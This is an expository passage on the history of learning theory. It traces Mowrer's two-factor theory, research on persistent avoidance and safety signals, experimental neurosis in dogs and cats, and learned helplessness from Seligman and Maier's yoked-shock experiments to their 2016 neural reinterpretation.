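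In this theory, a rat has a habit of pressing because it has learned to feel hopeful about the sensations of pressing, not because a stimulus is directly connected to the movement. Ribes, in *Nueva evidencia empírica sobre la versión revisada de la teoría bifactorial*, considers it one of the theory's main advantages that the same process explains both reward and punishment. That process would also cover both kinds of learning that Watson and Rayner mixed in Little Albert's case, by attaching Albert's fear to the sight of the rat and to the feeling of reaching for it.

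Ribes reviewed the evidence a few years later and found most of it favorable. In several experiments, animals paralyzed with the drug curare still acquired or lost conditioned reactions, so this learning doesn't require movement. That supports Mowrer's view that the emotion is what gets conditioned. But an animal that can't move gets no sensations from moving, so these experiments don't test his explanation of action.

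The theory also predicted that a neutral signal would become rewarding if it came just as a shock ended. Early results were mixed. In a study by Lawler, the signal did become a reinforcer, but the rats kept responding for it longer in a neutral place than in a frightening one, the opposite of what Mowrer expected. By 1966, studies of animals and people had produced clearer results, and Ribes considered the matter settled. Signals of reward can also keep an animal working for a long time. Donald Zimmerman got about 2,000 responses from animals by giving them nothing but an occasional signal of this kind. Critics suspected that the animals just liked operating the apparatus, but Fox and King got the same result with stricter controls.

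Mowrer's theory could also explain why punishment sometimes helps learning. Karl Muenzinger had found that animals learned to choose the correct one of two options faster if they were shocked for the correct choice on the way to the food. In Mowrer's terms, the shock can become a signal for hope because it comes before food. Later researchers found that the shocked animals also gave up sooner once the food stopped. This fits the theory too, because without the food, only the shock would follow the choice.

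### How an action gets started

Daniel Berlyne and Edward Wike raised the most serious objection to the 1960 theory. The sensations of pressing a lever can encourage a rat to continue only after it has begun to press. Mowrer explained why the rat finishes one action and abandons another, but not why it starts the right one.

Larry Stein, who studied the effects of electrical stimulation of the brain, suggested that animals might begin actions more or less at random. He argued that when one action earns food, the lack of food in effect punishes every other action. An animal would therefore stop a wrong movement almost as soon as it began. It could start and drop several wrong movements and still make the right one so quickly that an observer would see no hesitation.

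Choosing actions by beginning movements and cancelling the wrong ones could work for a rat in a bare box with few things to do. It seems much less likely to work for a pianist, who would have to begin and cancel many wrong movements between one note and the next. Mowrer's partial answer was that outside stimuli can call up the sensations of a movement in advance. The sight of the lever might remind the rat of pressing, which could make it feel hope before it moves. But that leaves unexplained why the rat is reminded of pressing and not of something else. Designers of reinforcement learning systems later dealt with this problem by having one part choose actions and another evaluate them.

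### Hope without a drop in fear

Mowrer defined all four states in the table as rises or falls in fear, so hope is a kind of fear reduction. This makes reasonable sense for an animal that expects a shock to end, but less for a hungry dog that hears someone fill its dish, because the dog usually becomes more excited, not calmer.

Feather (1963), in *Mowrer's revised two-factor theory and the motive-expectancy-value model*, defined hope as motivation to approach a reward and fear as motivation to avoid a punishment. Relief is a drop in the motivation to avoid, which happens when an expected punishment doesn't arrive or is milder than expected. Disappointment is a drop in the motivation to approach, which happens when an expected reward doesn't arrive or is smaller than expected.

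Feather also held that expectation is necessary for hope or fear but not sufficient. A woman may be certain that she will win a raffle and feel no hope because she doesn't want the prize. His model explains this by giving the prize a low value. Mowrer could reply that an unwanted prize would not reduce any drive, so its signal would never have come to arouse hope. The two accounts differ most clearly when someone's wants change. If the woman suddenly needs the prize, Feather's model implies that her hope should rise at once, whereas Mowrer's could explain that rise only if her drive changed the effect of a signal she had already learned.

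Later psychologists also disagreed about how relief relates to hope. Deutsch, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *How absent negativity relates to affect and motivation*, describe a theory by Jeffrey Gray that treats the two as the same because signals of safety and signals of reward both activate the system for approaching things. Other theorists class relief with avoidance, because a person feels it when an effort to avoid something is going well. Nearly all agree that relief is pleasant and requires a prior threat. Some also distinguish the end of pain from learning that expected pain won't come. Both can happen in a shuttle box, depending on whether the dog crosses before or after the shock begins.

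### Amsel and frustration

Amsel developed the part of the scheme in which an expected reward fails to arrive. He called the resulting state frustration and thought it could energize behavior. In 1952, he and Jacqueline Roussel trained hungry rats to run down an alley to a box of food, then down a second alley to more food. Once the rats had learned this, Amsel and Roussel left the first box empty on half the trials. The rats ran down the second alley faster after finding the first box empty than after finding food in it.

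Eating might have slowed the rats down on the other trials. Allan Wagner checked this in 1959 with rats that had never found food in the first box. They ran the second alley more slowly than rats that had learned to expect food in the first box and found none. An empty box therefore makes an animal run faster mainly when it expects food there.

Amsel held that frustration can also become conditioned. A rat that gets food on only some trials starts to anticipate frustration as it runs, but because it sometimes gets food anyway, it learns to keep going when it expects frustration. This would explain why Skinner's pigeons, which he had fed only now and then, kept pecking for so long after the food stopped. An animal that has always received food has never learned to persist, so it gives up sooner. Oxford University Press's *Chapter 9 Summary* attributes to frustration many such "paradoxical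 reward effects", in which rewards do less good than expected.

Ribes treats Amsel's theory as a special case of Mowrer's, but the two theories emphasize different effects. In Mowrer's, disappointment mainly weakens the behavior that led to it, while in Amsel's, frustration can make the next behavior more vigorous. Ribes allows for both effects and says that the way the reward is withdrawn determines which one occurs. This is reasonable, but it helps only if someone can predict which effect a given way of withdrawing the reward will have.

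### Rescorla and Solomon's two processes

In 1967, Robert Rescorla and Richard Solomon kept a looser form of Mowrer's central idea. They proposed that classical conditioning creates motivational states that strengthen or weaken behavior learned by operant conditioning. This fits a wide range of experiments. A signal of shock makes animals avoid shock more vigorously but press a lever for food less, and a signal of food usually makes them avoid shock less.

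Many researchers also assumed that the states aroused by food and by shock suppress each other, so that an animal can't be fully hopeful and fearful at once. Overmier and Payne tested this with 24 dogs. For seven days, one group heard a tone that always came before food, a second heard a tone that was never followed by food, and for a third the tones and food were unrelated. Then all the dogs had to learn to jump the barrier when they heard one of these tones. If hope suppresses fear, dogs should be slow to learn to fear a tone that used to mean food.

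The dogs whose tone had signaled food learned fastest. Before reaching ten avoidances in a row, they received shocks on about 21% of trials, compared with 30% for dogs whose tones had signaled nothing in particular and 37% for dogs whose tone had signaled no food. Overmier and Payne suggested that the dogs had learned to pay attention to the tone, whatever it signaled. Another experimenter had found that a signal of food suppresses avoidance in dogs that have already learned it. Hope may therefore interfere with acting on a fear without making the fear harder to learn.

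## 1953–1979: Avoidance that outlasts fear

Mowrer held that fear makes a dog jump the barrier in a shuttle box. If he was right, each time the dog jumps soon enough to avoid the shock, it meets the signal without the shock, so over a run of successful jumps its fear should extinguish and it should slow down, then stop jumping. The next shock would frighten it into jumping again, but if the experimenter has turned the shock off, the dog should stop for good.

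### Dogs that kept jumping

Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne tested this in 1953 with dogs that had learned to avoid a very strong shock by jumping a barrier at a signal. Solomon reports in *Punishment* that many dogs needed only 5 to 15 training trials before they began avoiding consistently. After the experimenters turned off the shock, the dogs kept jumping at the signal for 200 trials and showed no sign of stopping.

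The experimenters also timed the autonomic nervous system's reaction, which Mowrer had treated as the bodily basis of fear. Melzack (1954), in *The Effects of Early Experience on the Emotional Responses to Pain*, considered their results the most pertinent evidence against Mowrer. Within about ten trials of learning to avoid, the dogs were jumping before this reaction began, so it came too late to cause the jump. Most kept jumping long after all signs of the reaction had disappeared. Other experimenters had blocked the nerves that carry autonomic signals, and their animals still learned to avoid.

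This is good evidence that avoidance doesn't depend on a pounding heart. It is weaker evidence that the dogs weren't afraid, because fear might be a brain state that doesn't always show in the body. Later theorists redefined it this way. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 10 Summary* describes fear as "a central state or expectancy" rather than an observable reaction. Under this definition, Solomon's measurements don't refute the theory, but researchers need another way to measure fear.

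Solomon's group tried to stop the dogs from jumping. Blocking the jump with a glass barrier and shocking the dogs for jumping each worked on only a minority. Some of the punished dogs jumped faster. Using both methods together stopped most of the dogs. Solomon later noted that punishment often strengthens avoidance at first if it is the same event that the animal learned to avoid. J. Merrill Carlsmith had trained some rats to run from a shock and others to run from a loud horn, and then punished them for running. They stopped running sooner if he punished the shock-trained rats with the horn, or the horn-trained rats with the shock. Shocking a dog for jumping may make it jump more because the shock makes it afraid again.

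In 1954, Solomon and Wynne proposed an explanation, called anxiety conservation, that kept most of Mowrer's theory. Fear takes a moment to develop, and a practiced dog jumps before that happens. The fear doesn't extinguish, because extinction requires the signal to arouse fear without a shock following. If the dog is slow on one trial, it becomes afraid, the jump relieves the fear, and the dog is quick again for a while. They also suggested that a very painful shock may leave fear that never fully extinguishes.

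Donald Levis extended this idea to chains of signals. Suppose an animal hears a buzzer, sees a light, hears a tone, and then gets a shock. Once it has learned to respond to the buzzer, it no longer encounters the light or the tone, so it stays afraid of both. When its fear of the buzzer fades, it responds more slowly and the light comes on. The light frightens it, which renews its fear of the buzzer that came just before. Levis and his colleagues found that such chains can keep animals responding for a long time without further shocks. Many human fears probably have this structure. A man who is afraid of driving on highways may feel uneasy when he picks up his car keys. If he always puts them down again, he never finds out whether the highway would still frighten him.

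Avoidance trained with milder shocks and a single signal often extinguishes, as Mowrer's theory predicts, so the extreme persistence seen in Solomon's dogs is not universal.

### Fear in a well-trained rat

Anxiety conservation implies that a practiced animal would still be afraid if it couldn't escape the signal. Kamin, Charles Brimer and Abraham Black tested this in rats in 1963. They first trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then moved them to a shuttle box and trained them to avoid shock by jumping when they heard a signal. One group stopped training after a single avoidance, and the others after 3, 9 or 27 avoidances in a row. The experimenters then returned all the rats to the lever and played the signal while the rats pressed for food. Jumping no longer ended the signal, so any remaining fear could reduce their pressing.

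Rats that had avoided shock 27 times in a row slowed their pressing for food less at the signal than rats that had avoided it nine times in a row. They were the best at avoiding, but they seem to have been less afraid of the signal. They had received at least as many pairings of the signal with shock, since they had gone through the same training and then continued. All the rats pressed for food under the same conditions, so the food schedule can't explain the difference.

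The original prediction was therefore half right, since fear declined as successful avoidances accumulated but avoidance didn't. A defender of Mowrer can reply that the rats still had some fear, and that an easy, practiced response may need only a little. This is fair, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the strength of avoidance reflects the strength of fear.

In 1977, Mark Starr and Susan Mineka gave pairs of rats the same signals and shocks, but only one rat in each pair could control them. Between the 9th and the 27th avoidance in a row, fear declined in the rats with control but not in their partners. Both had heard the same signals without shock, so ordinary extinction can't fully explain the decline. A partner's fear also declined if it received a separate signal each time the other rat responded, which suggests that fear declined mainly because the rats knew the danger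 had passed.

Another explanation is that the jump becomes a habit after enough practice, and the signal then triggers it directly. *The birth, death and resurrection of avoidance* (2016) proposes that freezing, deliberate avoidance and habitual avoidance each have their own brain circuits. A habit acquired because of fear could therefore continue without it. Later reinforcement learning models explain this persistence by separating what an animal does from how it evaluates its situation.

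### Shocks without a warning

Mowrer's theory requires something for the animal to be afraid of, but Murray Sidman showed in 1953 that rats could learn to avoid shocks without a warning signal such as a tone or light. In a typical arrangement, a rat gets a brief shock every 5 seconds until it presses a lever, and each press postpones the next shock by 20 seconds. A rat that always presses again within 20 seconds gets no more shocks, and rats learned to press steadily.

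Mowrer's supporters replied that the passage of time can be a signal. A shock never comes right after the rat presses, but one is close if the rat last pressed 18 seconds ago. The rat could become more afraid as time passes, and pressing would relieve the fear by resetting the time until the next shock. This is reasonable, since animals can time such intervals.

Richard Herrnstein and Philip Hineline then gave rats shocks at random intervals, so the rats couldn't use timing to avoid them. In one version of their 1966 experiment, a rat that didn't press a lever had a 30% chance of a shock every two seconds. Pressing lowered the chance to 10% until the next shock, when it returned to 30%. The average wait for a shock was about 7 seconds without a press and 20 seconds after one. Although a shock sometimes came right after a press, 17 of the 18 rats learned to press.

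Herrnstein concluded that a lower rate of shock is itself a reinforcer and that fear adds nothing to the explanation. His view has its own problem, because a rat can't detect a rate at any one moment. It has to compare how often shocks come after pressing with how often they come otherwise, over a period that Herrnstein's principle doesn't specify.

James Dinsmoor defended Mowrer's approach in 2001. A rat always feels and hears itself press a lever, and fewer shocks follow those sensations than follow its other activities. The sensations could therefore become signals of relative safety and reinforce pressing. Ben Williams also argued that the evidence for the two-factor theory was strong. Some of this evidence comes from safety signals that experimenters can control. Krypotos and colleagues describe an experiment in which Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo taught dogs that one tone came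 before shock and that another meant no shock was coming. The dogs jumped at the first tone and held back at the second. Rats also learn bar pressing faster when it lets them into a safe place than when it only cancels the shock.

Safety signals also explain how animals learn to avoid when their response doesn't end the warning signal, which the original theory couldn't easily account for. But in experiments like Herrnstein and Hineline's, researchers can't test whether the feeling of pressing matters, because they can't remove it. A theory is very hard to refute if its defenders can always propose a suitable signal inside the animal. Dinsmoor could reasonably answer that such sensations exist, and that animals learn about similar signals when an experimenter provides them.

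### Easy and difficult responses

How readily an animal learns to avoid shock depends greatly on which response the experimenter chooses, though the choice shouldn't matter much if a drop in fear reinforces whatever the animal has just done. Solomon compared dogs in the shuttle box with 30 dogs that W. J. Brogden had trained to avoid shock by lifting a forepaw. Brogden's dogs took roughly 200 to 600 trials to avoid reliably. Harold Schlosberg found that rats never avoided shock by lifting a paw on more than 30% of trials, and each success made the next one less likely.

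Solomon thought this was because lifting a paw is too much like a reflex. The shock forces the paw up within about a third of a second, whereas a dog tries various things before it first crosses a barrier. He and Lucille Turner found a similar difference in people. Many failed to learn to avoid a shock by twitching a toe but quickly learned to avoid it by moving a knob.

Robert Bolles offered a different explanation in 1970. He pointed out that a wild animal can't learn to avoid predators by trial and error, because the first error may kill it. It must already have ways to defend itself, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, which Bolles called species-specific defense reactions. When an animal is afraid, it does one of these things and little else. A rat therefore learns almost at once to avoid shock by running, since it only has to learn when to be afraid. It learns much more slowly to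 rear up in a running wheel, and many rats never reliably learn to press a lever at a warning signal. Bolles thought such responses emerge only after shocks have punished the natural ones.

Each explanation accounts for something the other doesn't. Solomon's can't explain why frightened rats find it so difficult to press a lever, because lever pressing isn't a reflex. Bolles's has trouble with human experiments, since people find it so easy to move a knob even though that isn't a natural human defense. Krypotos and colleagues add that Bolles didn't specify how afraid an animal must be before its choices narrow, and that he had trouble explaining why access to a safe place speeds up bar pressing.

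If running away is part of how a rat reacts to danger, as Bolles proposed, then pairing a signal with shock may be enough to produce it, and the relief that follows may contribute very little. Krypotos's group found signs of this in people. They paired one geometric shape with shock, showed another without shock, and then removed the electrodes. In a task where responses had no effect on the shapes, people were still faster to make a symbolic movement away from the shape paired with shock than towards it, even though nothing had reinforced that movement.

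### Knowing what would happen

Martin Seligman and James Johnston explained persistent avoidance in 1973 using expectations, which the behaviorists had tried to do without. In their theory, an animal prefers no shock to shock, and it learns to expect no shock if it jumps and a shock if it doesn't. It jumps because of the preference and the two expectations together. Fear is a separate reaction that the animal learns by classical conditioning, and it can extinguish without changing either expectation.

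Suppose the experimenter turns off the shock after a dog has learned to jump. The dog jumps and no shock comes, as it expected. It still expects a shock if it stays put, but it never does, so it never discovers that this expectation is now wrong. It could go on jumping for years without being afraid, just as a careful driver fastens a seat belt on every trip without dread.

The theory also predicts that the jumping should end if the animal is made to stay with the signal and finds out that nothing happens. Psychologists call this response prevention, and it often reduces avoidance more effectively than presenting the signal while the animal is free to respond. The glass barrier's weak effect on Solomon's dogs fits the theory less well. A dog might have learned only that it was safe while the glass was in place, but Seligman and Johnston's theory doesn't predict when an animal will draw that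 conclusion.

Krypotos and colleagues note two larger gaps in the theory. It treats all responses alike, so it can't explain the differences Bolles described, and it doesn't connect fear with expectation. Solomon's dogs became afraid again when they couldn't jump, which is puzzling if their fear had simply extinguished. Peter Lovibond later filled the second gap by proposing that fear comes from expectation. In his version, a dog is calm when it can jump because it expects no shock, and afraid when it can't because it expects one.

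An experiment by Jan De Houwer's group supports the idea that avoidance leaves the expectation of harm in place. People learned that pressing a certain key prevented the shock that normally followed a stimulus. They later expected a shock more strongly when they couldn't use the key than when they could. But these results are people's ratings of what they thought would happen, and they don't show that rats and dogs reason the same way.

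### When a patient's fear and avoidance disagree

Clinicians met the same problem in people, who can also say whether they are afraid. In the late 1960s, Peter Lang argued that fear shows in what people say, what they do and how their bodies react, and that these three are only loosely connected. One patient may say she is terrified of snakes while her heart rate barely changes, and another may calmly pick up a snake while his heart pounds.

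In 1974, Stanley Rachman and Ray Hodgson used the term desynchrony to describe how these measures can also change at different speeds during treatment. A patient may start using elevators weeks before she stops feeling afraid in them, or she may lose the fear and still take the stairs. Rachman and Hodgson expected the measures to agree best when fear was intense. Animal experiments had produced similar mismatches. For example, after response prevention, rats that no longer avoided a signal often still showed fear of it.

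Rachman concluded in 1976 that psychologists should give up the two-factor theory as a general account of fear and avoidance. People sometimes avoid things without fear and sometimes face things that frighten them badly, so fear is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoidance. Many patients also can't recall any painful event that could have conditioned their fear. Rachman didn't deny that fear often starts avoidance. Mineka reached a similar position in a 1979 review, concluding that fear is a much better explanation of how animals learn avoidance than of why they continue it.

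The theory influenced exposure therapy, in which a patient repeatedly faces what he fears. Therapists often told patients not to leave until their fear had fallen, because the relief of leaving early might reinforce escape. Krypotos and colleagues cite later studies by Rachman and others in which patients improved about equally whether they left while their fear was high or low.

Avoidance can also keep a fear alive. A man who is afraid of having a panic attack on a plane may fly only with a tranquilizer in his pocket. Having the pill might keep him calm on every flight, but if no attack comes, he can credit the pill and remain convinced that flying without it is dangerous. *Avoidance and its bi-directional relationship with conditioned fear* calls this "protection from extinction" and also describes how people may treat their own avoidance as evidence of danger.

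Avoidance therefore doesn't show that an animal or a person is afraid, even if the avoidance began with fear. Skinner's account of emotion fits this better than Mowrer's, because Skinner never identified fear with a single response. A dog that jumps promptly but otherwise behaves normally has only one of the many tendencies he grouped under the word "afraid". But the dog hasn't necessarily lost its fear, since it may be calm only because it can jump. Blocking the jump helps to tell whether it has. If the dog stays calm, it was probably jumping out of habit, and if it panics, the jump was keeping its fear away.

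## 1914–2016: Experimental neurosis and learned helplessness

Most of the animals in these conditioning experiments learned about a particular signal or response. Training can also disturb an animal more widely, making it agitated or passive in situations it used to handle well. Pavlov called one such disturbance experimental neurosis. In the 1960s, psychologists found another, learned helplessness, in which an animal that has received shocks it couldn't stop later fails to escape shocks even when it can.

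### The circle and the ellipse

Nataliia Shenger-Krestovnikova, who worked in Pavlov's laboratory, fed a dog after showing it a circle of light but not after showing it an ellipse. *Of animals and men* (Ruiz and Sánchez, 2012) dates this experiment to 1914, while *Ivan Pavlov, Conditioned Reflexes and Experimental Neuroses* (Boakes, 2023) dates it to about 1921. The first ellipse was twice as long as it was wide, and the dog soon salivated only at the circle. Shenger-Krestovnikova then made the ellipse rounder in stages, until the ratio of its axes was 9:8.

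Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, reports that the dog partly learned to tell the 9:8 ellipse from the circle, but over three weeks it got worse and finally couldn't do it at all. The dog, which had always been quiet, now squealed and wriggled in its stand, tore off equipment with its teeth, and barked violently when taken into the room. It also failed with the original 2:1 ellipse. Relearning that easy discrimination took twice as long as learning it the first time, and the dog gradually calmed down as it improved. When the 9:8 ellipse returned, the dog got it right once, then failed again and became as agitated as before.

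Pavlov thought that the circle excited the dog's cortex and the ellipse inhibited it, and that the two processes clashed when the shapes became too similar. He gave the same explanation for an earlier experiment by Maria Eroféeva, who had used an electric current on the skin as a signal for food. She strengthened the current gradually, until a dog licked its lips and salivated at a shock that would normally have made it struggle. The dog kept responding this way for months. Then she began applying the current to new places on the skin, and at one of them the dog suddenly reacted violently. From then on, even a very weak current at the original place had the same effect. Two other dogs broke down too. One of the three could begin relearning after three months, but the other two still couldn't after a longer time.

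The clash between excitation and inhibition was speculation. Boakes notes that Pavlov still pictured the brain as a continuous net through which waves of both spread, a view that was already out of date.

### Conflict or conditioned anxiety

Jules Masserman, an American psychiatrist and psychoanalyst, produced a similar disturbance in cats and described it in a 1943 book. He trained each cat to open a food box at a signal. Later, when the cat tried to open the box, he blasted air at its head or shocked it. *Neurosis and Alcohol* (1944) reports that sixteen cats put through a severe conflict of this sort developed inhibitions, phobias and bodily signs of anxiety, and lost their dominance over other cats. Masserman thought the cause was the conflict between approaching the food box out of hunger and avoiding it out of fear. Scientific American's *Small Jets of Air Make Cats Neurotic* (1950)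 gives his view that neuroses can arise when two patterns of behavior come from incompatible needs or can't both happen at once.

Joseph Wolpe, a South African psychiatrist, repeated the work and reached a different conclusion. In a passage from his 1958 book that Masserman quoted in a review, Wolpe wrote that a few painful but harmless shocks in a small cage were enough to make cats lastingly neurotic. If so, the cats didn't need a conflict over food to become neurotic. The cage had become a conditioned stimulus for anxiety, as the rat supposedly had for Albert.

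Both men found that they could cure the cats by getting them to eat where they had been afraid. According to the textbook chapter *Desensitization and exposure therapies*, Masserman thought that feeding overcame the conflict, while Wolpe thought that it made the cage a signal for food instead of shock. The cure is consistent with both explanations. Wolpe had better evidence about the cause, but it doesn't rule out that conflict contributed in Masserman's cats.

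If eating could displace a cat's anxiety, as Wolpe thought, some other calming response might displace a patient's. He presented a treatment of this kind, systematic desensitization, in *The systematic desensitization treatment of neuroses* (Wolpe, 1961). The patient learns to relax deeply and ranks the situations he fears. He then imagines the mildest one while relaxed, and moves to the next only when the first no longer makes him anxious. Someone afraid of spiders might start with a small dead one on the far side of a room. Mary Cover Jones had moved a rabbit closer to Peter on much the same principle.

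### Was it a neurosis?

Pavlov defined neurosis as a disturbance lasting weeks, months or years that showed mainly in an animal's conditioned reflexes. Ruiz and Sánchez note that he also wrote that drawing analogies between his dogs and neurotic people was "hardly attainable" for a physiologist like him. Later researchers were less cautious and compared their animals to soldiers with war neuroses.

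The ellipse dog was probably frustrated, in Amsel's sense, because it was hungry, harnessed and no longer able to tell when food was coming. That would explain its agitation without an illness. Its failure with the 2:1 ellipse is more surprising, but it may have been too agitated to look carefully at the screen. Shenger-Krestovnikova had no comparison dog that spent as many weeks in the stand with only easy shapes.

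Other cases suggest that a hard discrimination isn't necessary. In 1927, the American physiologist Howard Liddell was in a hurry for data and increased a sheep's daily trials from 10 to 20. In each trial, the sheep heard a metronome and then received a weak shock. The sheep became agitated and stayed that way even in sessions without signals or shocks. Its twin, whose thyroid gland Liddell had removed, remained calm. Liddell came to believe that all conditioning leads to "emotional disaster" if it goes on long enough, which is hard to reconcile with the many dogs that stayed calm through years of Pavlov's experiments.

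Researchers could also misinterpret the symptoms. Norman Maier won a prize for work on rats that had convulsions when he forced them to make choices in a problem with no solution. By the end of the 1950s, many psychologists had concluded that the convulsions were mainly a reaction to loud, high-pitched noise.

In some cases the disturbance continued long after the training that caused it, so "neurosis" meant more than agitation. But the animals went through very different procedures and reacted differently, and nobody showed that they all had the same disorder.

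### Dogs that did not escape

*Learned helplessness at fifty* (Maier and Seligman, 2016) recounts a discovery that began with a failed test of Mowrer's theory. In the early 1960s, Solomon's students strapped dogs into a hammock and gave them 64 shocks, each after a tone. They expected the tone to later frighten the dogs into jumping the barrier in a shuttle box sooner. Instead, many of the dogs sat in the box through the shocks.

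In *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, Overmier and Seligman (1967) left out the tone and gave three groups of eight dogs different schedules of inescapable shock. A day later, each dog had ten trials in a shuttle box. The lights dimmed, and ten seconds later a shock began and continued until the dog jumped the barrier or 50 seconds had passed. Eight dogs that had received no earlier shocks failed to escape on 16 of their 80 trials. The eight that had received 64 five-second shocks failed on 68 trials, and five of them never escaped. The two groups that had received shorter shocks failed on 55 and 42 trials.

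A dog new to shock barked, ran and jumped until it got over the barrier. The others began in the same way but soon fell silent and stopped moving. Even when one jumped and ended the shock, it often sat through the next one. The dogs were physically able to jump, and some crossed the barrier between trials.

To test whether the dogs had got used to shock, Overmier and Seligman used a stronger shock in the shuttle box, and a new group of dogs still failed on 54 of 80 trials. The dogs might also have learned to tense their muscles in the hammock in a way that made the shocks hurt less, and this habit might later have interfered with jumping. To rule this out, the experimenters paralyzed dogs with curare during the inescapable shocks. After recovering, these dogs failed on 47 trials, compared with 13 for dogs that had been paralyzed without shocks. But if 48 hours passed between the hammock and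 the shuttle box, dogs escaped about as well as if they had never been shocked.

### The same shocks with and without control

Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether dogs later failed to escape shock because of the earlier shocks themselves or because they had been unable to stop them. They used three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the escape group received 64 shocks in the hammock and could end each one by pressing a panel with their heads. Dogs in the "yoked" group received the same number of shocks at the same strength but could not end them. Each shock lasted as long as the escape group's average for that trial, so the total length was about the same for both groups (226 seconds for the yoked dogs). The third group received no shocks in the hammock. All the dogs had ten trials in the shuttle box the next day.

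| Treatment in the hammock | Average failures in 10 trials | Dogs that failed 9 or 10 times |
|---|---|---|
| Shock the dog could end | 2.63 | 0 of 8 |
| Same shock, no control | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| No shock | 2.25 | 1 of 8 |

If the amount of shock had caused the failures, the escape group would have done as badly as the yoked group. Earlier experiments could not have ruled this explanation out, because they compared only shocked dogs with unshocked ones. The experimenters dropped two dogs that failed to learn to press the panel, which might have left the escape group with unusually good learners. One of the two later escaped normally in the shuttle box, and the other was too ill to test.

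Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock. Maier and Seligman (1976), in *Learned Helplessness*, define control using two probabilities. An animal has control over an outcome if, for some response,

**P(outcome | response) ≠ P(outcome | no response)**

Suppose a shock has a 20% chance of ending in the next second. The dog has control if pressing a panel raises that chance to 90%, but not if the chance stays at 20% whatever the dog does, even though the shock will sometimes end just after a press.

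A second experiment showed that experience of control could protect a dog from helplessness. Nine dogs first had ten trials in the shuttle box, where they could escape the shocks, and then received inescapable shocks in the hammock. They struggled more in the hammock than dogs without this experience and escaped normally afterward. Seligman and Maier called this effect immunization. Dogs that first received inescapable shocks in the shuttle box were not protected. *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog* (Seligman, Maier and Geer, 1968) reported that repeatedly forcing helpless dogs to make the response that ended the shock could cure them.

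Of about 150 dogs that received inescapable shock between 1965 and 1969, roughly two thirds became helpless and failed to learn to escape, while the rest seemed completely normal. About 5% of dogs with no earlier shock in the laboratory also failed to learn. Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before they reached the laboratory explained these differences, but they had no records to check.

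### Inactivity, depletion and safety

The theory offended behaviorists because it attributed to dogs the belief that their actions had no effect. When it was presented at a conference, Richard Herrnstein objected that animals learn responses and don't learn that responses are useless.

A more conventional explanation was that the dogs had learned to be inactive. Some shocks in the hammock must have ended while a dog happened to be still, which could have reinforced keeping still. Steven Maier tested this in 1970 with dogs that could end the shock in the hammock only by staying still. If learned inactivity caused helplessness, these dogs should have been the most helpless. But Maier and Seligman report that the dogs readily learned to jump the barrier. In learning to keep still, they had also learned that their behavior could end the shock.

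Jay Weiss proposed instead that severe, uncontrollable stress depletes norepinephrine, a chemical that some neurons use to send signals, leaving the animal too inactive to escape. This would explain why dogs recovered within 48 hours. Weiss found that inescapable shock depleted norepinephrine in the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem, and *The effects of stress on avoidance in rodents* (2022) notes that later research confirmed a role for reduced norepinephrine activity. But this account doesn't explain how an animal's control over a shock could change its chemistry. Lack of energy also fits poorly with dogs that sat through shock and then, at the end of the session, bounded across the box to leave through an open door.

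Another possible explanation is that the yoked dog is more afraid, because the yoked design equalizes the shocks but not what the animals know about when the next one is coming. A dog that ends a shock by pressing a panel also learns from its own movement that it is safe for the next minute or so. The yoked dog has no such signal. Thomas Minor and others gave animals a light or tone at the end of each inescapable shock, and this was enough to prevent the later failure to escape.

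### Helplessness in people

Hiroto and Seligman (1975) exposed college students to loud noise that they could or couldn't turn off, or gave them problems that did or didn't have a solution. Students who had faced inescapable noise were later worse at solving anagrams, and students who had faced unsolvable problems were later worse at escaping noise. Because the two tasks have so little in common, the students had probably learned to expect failure in general rather than picked up a bad habit.

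But failing at one thing doesn't make most people helpless at everything. In 1978, Lyn Abramson, Seligman and John Teasdale revised the theory for humans to include how a person explains a failure. A student who fails an exam might decide that she will never be able to do mathematics, that she is bad at all schoolwork, or that she was tired that morning. The revised theory predicted that her helplessness would last a long time if she thought the cause was permanent, and would extend to many situations if she thought it affected everything she did. Later studies largely supported these predictions. The revision also moved the theory further from conditioning, because two people could form different expectations from the same events.

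### The theory turned around

Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, list several findings that the original theory couldn't explain well. It isn't clear why an animal that has learned that nothing it does matters would recover in two or three days. Inescapable shock also makes rats eat less, avoid other rats and learn new fears more easily, and a belief about escape doesn't obviously explain all of these effects.

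In 2016, Maier and Seligman concluded that they had got the theory backward. Passivity is an unlearned reaction to prolonged aversive events, but an animal can learn that it has control. Their original experiment fits both theories. On the newer theory, the yoked dogs became passive because they had received a lot of shock, and the escape group would have too if they hadn't learned that they could stop it. Comparing the three groups can't show whether lack of control causes passivity or control prevents it.

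The evidence for the reversal came mostly from male rats. A rat in the escape group could end a shock to its tail by turning a wheel, while its yoked partner received the same shock but couldn't end it. Inescapable shock strongly activated serotonin neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, but escapable shock didn't. Damaging this nucleus prevented the later passivity, and activating its serotonin neurons with a drug produced passivity without any shock.

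The brain areas that excite the nucleus during shock responded equally whether or not the rat had control. This is evidence against the original theory, which could still have explained the findings above if learning that it had no control was what activated the nucleus. The difference came from the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, which became active when the rat could end the shock and sent signals that quieted the nucleus.

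Experimenters then temporarily silenced this part of the cortex during the shocks. Rats in the escape group still learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but they later failed to escape in a shuttle box, just like rats that had never had control. Silencing made no difference to yoked rats. This is some evidence against one explanation that could save the original theory, that the silenced rats in the escape group failed to notice their control and concluded that they had none. If that were so, silencing might also have stopped yoked rats from learning that they had no control. When experimenters instead activated the same area during inescapable shock, the rats later escaped well, although they had never had control over the shocks.

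The circuit also explains how long the effects last. Inescapable shock makes the serotonin neurons overreact for a few days, roughly as long as the passivity persists. Having control over shock changes the prefrontal cells for longer. In one experiment, control over shock in adolescence protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later. When experimenters blocked protein synthesis in the prefrontal cortex, the rats still learned to turn the wheel but gained no lasting protection.

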